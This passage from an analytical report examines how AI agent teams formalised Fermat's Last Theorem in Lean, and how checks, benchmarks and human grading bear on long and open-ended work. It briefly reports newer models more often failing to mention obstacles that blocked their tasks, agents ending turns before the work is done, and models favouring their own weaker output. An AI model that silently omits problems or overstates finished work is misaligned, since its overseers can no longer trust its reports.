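This supports the view that many failures come from the scaffold, since the agents failed at the same project without the shared tree. But a later run suggests that a stronger model needs less help. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents using an early version of that model produced the proof again in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They used a third as many output tokens, and their proof was one seventh as long.

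The second run was easier in some ways. The agents received a list of 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas (smaller supporting results) already proved in the first run. They also had a shared database where they could claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The newer model could organise its own records with general tools, but it still had a place to store them outside its context.

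### What Lean caught, and what it missed

Lean rejects a proof with a gap, so one agent's mistake can't pass unnoticed into the work that depends on it. On day 9, for instance, a file failed with several "Ambiguous term" errors. The agent worked out that Mathlib, Lean's main library, had two different things called Gamma, and decided to use the full name of the one it meant.

However, Lean can't check whether an unproved statement is true, so an agent could spend days trying to prove a false one. Other agents caught most of the false statements described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* by reviewing them. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma, but another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued through. On day 9, agents corrected a false statement and finished the whole branch that depended on it less than three hours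 later.

A false statement that the reviewers missed would have delayed the project, but it could not have made the final theorem wrong, because no agent could have proved that statement. The hospital agent had no such protection, and its score went up when it wrongly split the data by row.

Prove2Me's "Proved" mark also needed checking, because the platform tests each proof separately. When a staff member asked whether the theorem was finished, one agent said it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Anthropic then recompiled every theorem outside the platform and built the whole tree as a single project. One outside tool confirmed that the theorem was the intended one, and two separate checkers accepted the entire proof.

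### A correct proof that is hard to maintain

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with human-written Lean. Claude's answer describes code that is correct but fragile:

- About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project.
- One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.
- An upgrade to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib forced changes in 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair.
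- A clean build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

These are a model's counts of its own work, and it's hard to say how unusual the repairs are without the same figures for a human project of similar size. But Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, told Anthropic that such proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon".

Some of the duplication came from the same design that kept the agents on track. Each agent proved its statement in isolation, so it often wrote its own copy of a helper result that another agent had already written. Sharing those results would have shortened the proof but made the files depend on one another, so a change to one could have interrupted many agents' work. The much shorter proof from the second run suggests that a lot of the length was avoidable, though the 47 ready-made lemmas may account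 for some of the reduction.

The project also had a known route to follow. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The result is strong evidence that agents can carry out a long plan, but much weaker evidence that they would choose a good plan for an unsolved problem.

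### Work that people have to judge

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

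On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a problem for any scaffold in which a model reviews its own work, because the agent may leave a weak first attempt unrevised.

The all-or-nothing result makes the models look worse than the averages do. A model could improve a lot and still fall short of an employee on every task, and some new employees might fall short too. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Still, the 17-point difference between two models with nearly equal benchmark results shows how little those results can reveal about this kind of work.

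Newer models have become worse at reporting problems in some tests. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. In the hospital project, the equivalent would be an agent that can't find the laboratory results, builds its model without them and doesn't tell anyone. OpenAI added instructions to its Codex scaffold that substantially reduce these omissions, so people who use the same model in another scaffold may see more of them.

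Some old problems remain in Anthropic's newest models too. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's guide for developers, has advice on agents that end a turn before the work is done, or repeat existing code instead of merging it. OpenHands also ended its turns too early on MLE-bench in 2024, and repeated code left the hospital project with two copies of its date function. The guide gives no frequencies, so both problems may now be rarer.

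### A widening gap?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning relies on quick, checkable results, while the value of some research ideas only becomes clear after years.

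METR's results partly fit this. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design any evaluation that METR's staff found useful. But progress on checkable work has been quick from one release to the next. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. People also benefit from newer models. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight with the older Opus 4.6.

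But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Both claims can be true, because the gap will widen if checkable work improves faster than open-ended work, even when both are improving. Showing that the gap is growing requires measuring both kinds of work on the same scale over several generations of models. The closest earlier comparison, by Kwa and colleagues at METR in 2025, found similar rates of improvement on messier and less messy tasks. But all of those tasks could be scored automatically, so the study didn't include the sort of judgement Kapoor and colleagues have in mind.

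Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to verify. It found no speed-up on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine learning code for unusual problems. A program scores that benchmark too, so automatic scoring evidently doesn't guarantee faster progress. Epoch suggests the cause is that models take the test without outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a speed-up.

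The largest claimed gap is between benchmarks and everyday work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons from models' benchmark results and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Much of that difference could come from whose time is being counted. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same tasks. If the companies measure tasks by the time their own experts need, and METR by the time an outsider needs, adjusting for this would shrink a 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. The remaining gap could still reflect a real weakness on messy work. Naam's calculation also relies on an estimated conversion from one benchmark scale to another,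 so the exact ratios are unreliable.

### Length or a reliable check?

If length were what defeats agents, the Fermat project should have been hopeless, while scoring a single philosophical argument should have been easy. The results were the other way round. Comparing long projects with one another also points to the importance of checks:

| | Someone or something reliable checks the work as it goes | No reliable check during the work |
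|---|---|---|
| Short task | Repairing a bug with good tests: recent models usually succeed | Scoring an argument: models do worse than people |
| Long project | The Fermat proof: success, with a tree of small statements | FeatureArc: success falls from 62.7% of first stages to 28.5% of whole features |

These projects differ in many ways besides their checks, so the table is suggestive at best. FeatureArc included recent models, so outdated models can't fully explain its result. But its agents worked alone on unfamiliar software, with much less computing power than the Fermat team had.

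Checking matters more as a project grows, because errors accumulate. Suppose agents get each of 29,511 theorems right 99.99% of the time, and a single undetected error invalidates the whole proof. Without a check, the chance that the whole proof is correct is 0.9999 to the power of 29,511, or about 5%. Lean rejects failed proofs so that the agent can try again, and even an agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten can finish, given enough time and budget.

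A reliable check also reduces how much an agent has to keep track of in a long project. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, the agent can use it without remembering the proof or wondering whether it is sound. Good tests do the same for software, to a lesser extent. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system, a demanding test that it could not pass with stored answers.

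Most software is checked less completely than a Lean proof, because tests cover only part of its behaviour and rarely measure its structure. On SlopCodeBench, newer models duplicate code much less than older ones, but the complexity of their code is often just as concentrated in a few functions. Long tasks are therefore still risky in ordinary software, because each stage can pass on faults that no test has found.

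The divide would narrow if models could supply the missing checks themselves. Agents on the Fermat project successfully reviewed one another's statements, but they could settle disputes with counterexamples, and Lean provided a further check on any errors they missed. A reviewer of a research plan or software design has no equally decisive test. Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work suggests that, for now, an agent's approval of a plan or design is a poor substitute for a person's.
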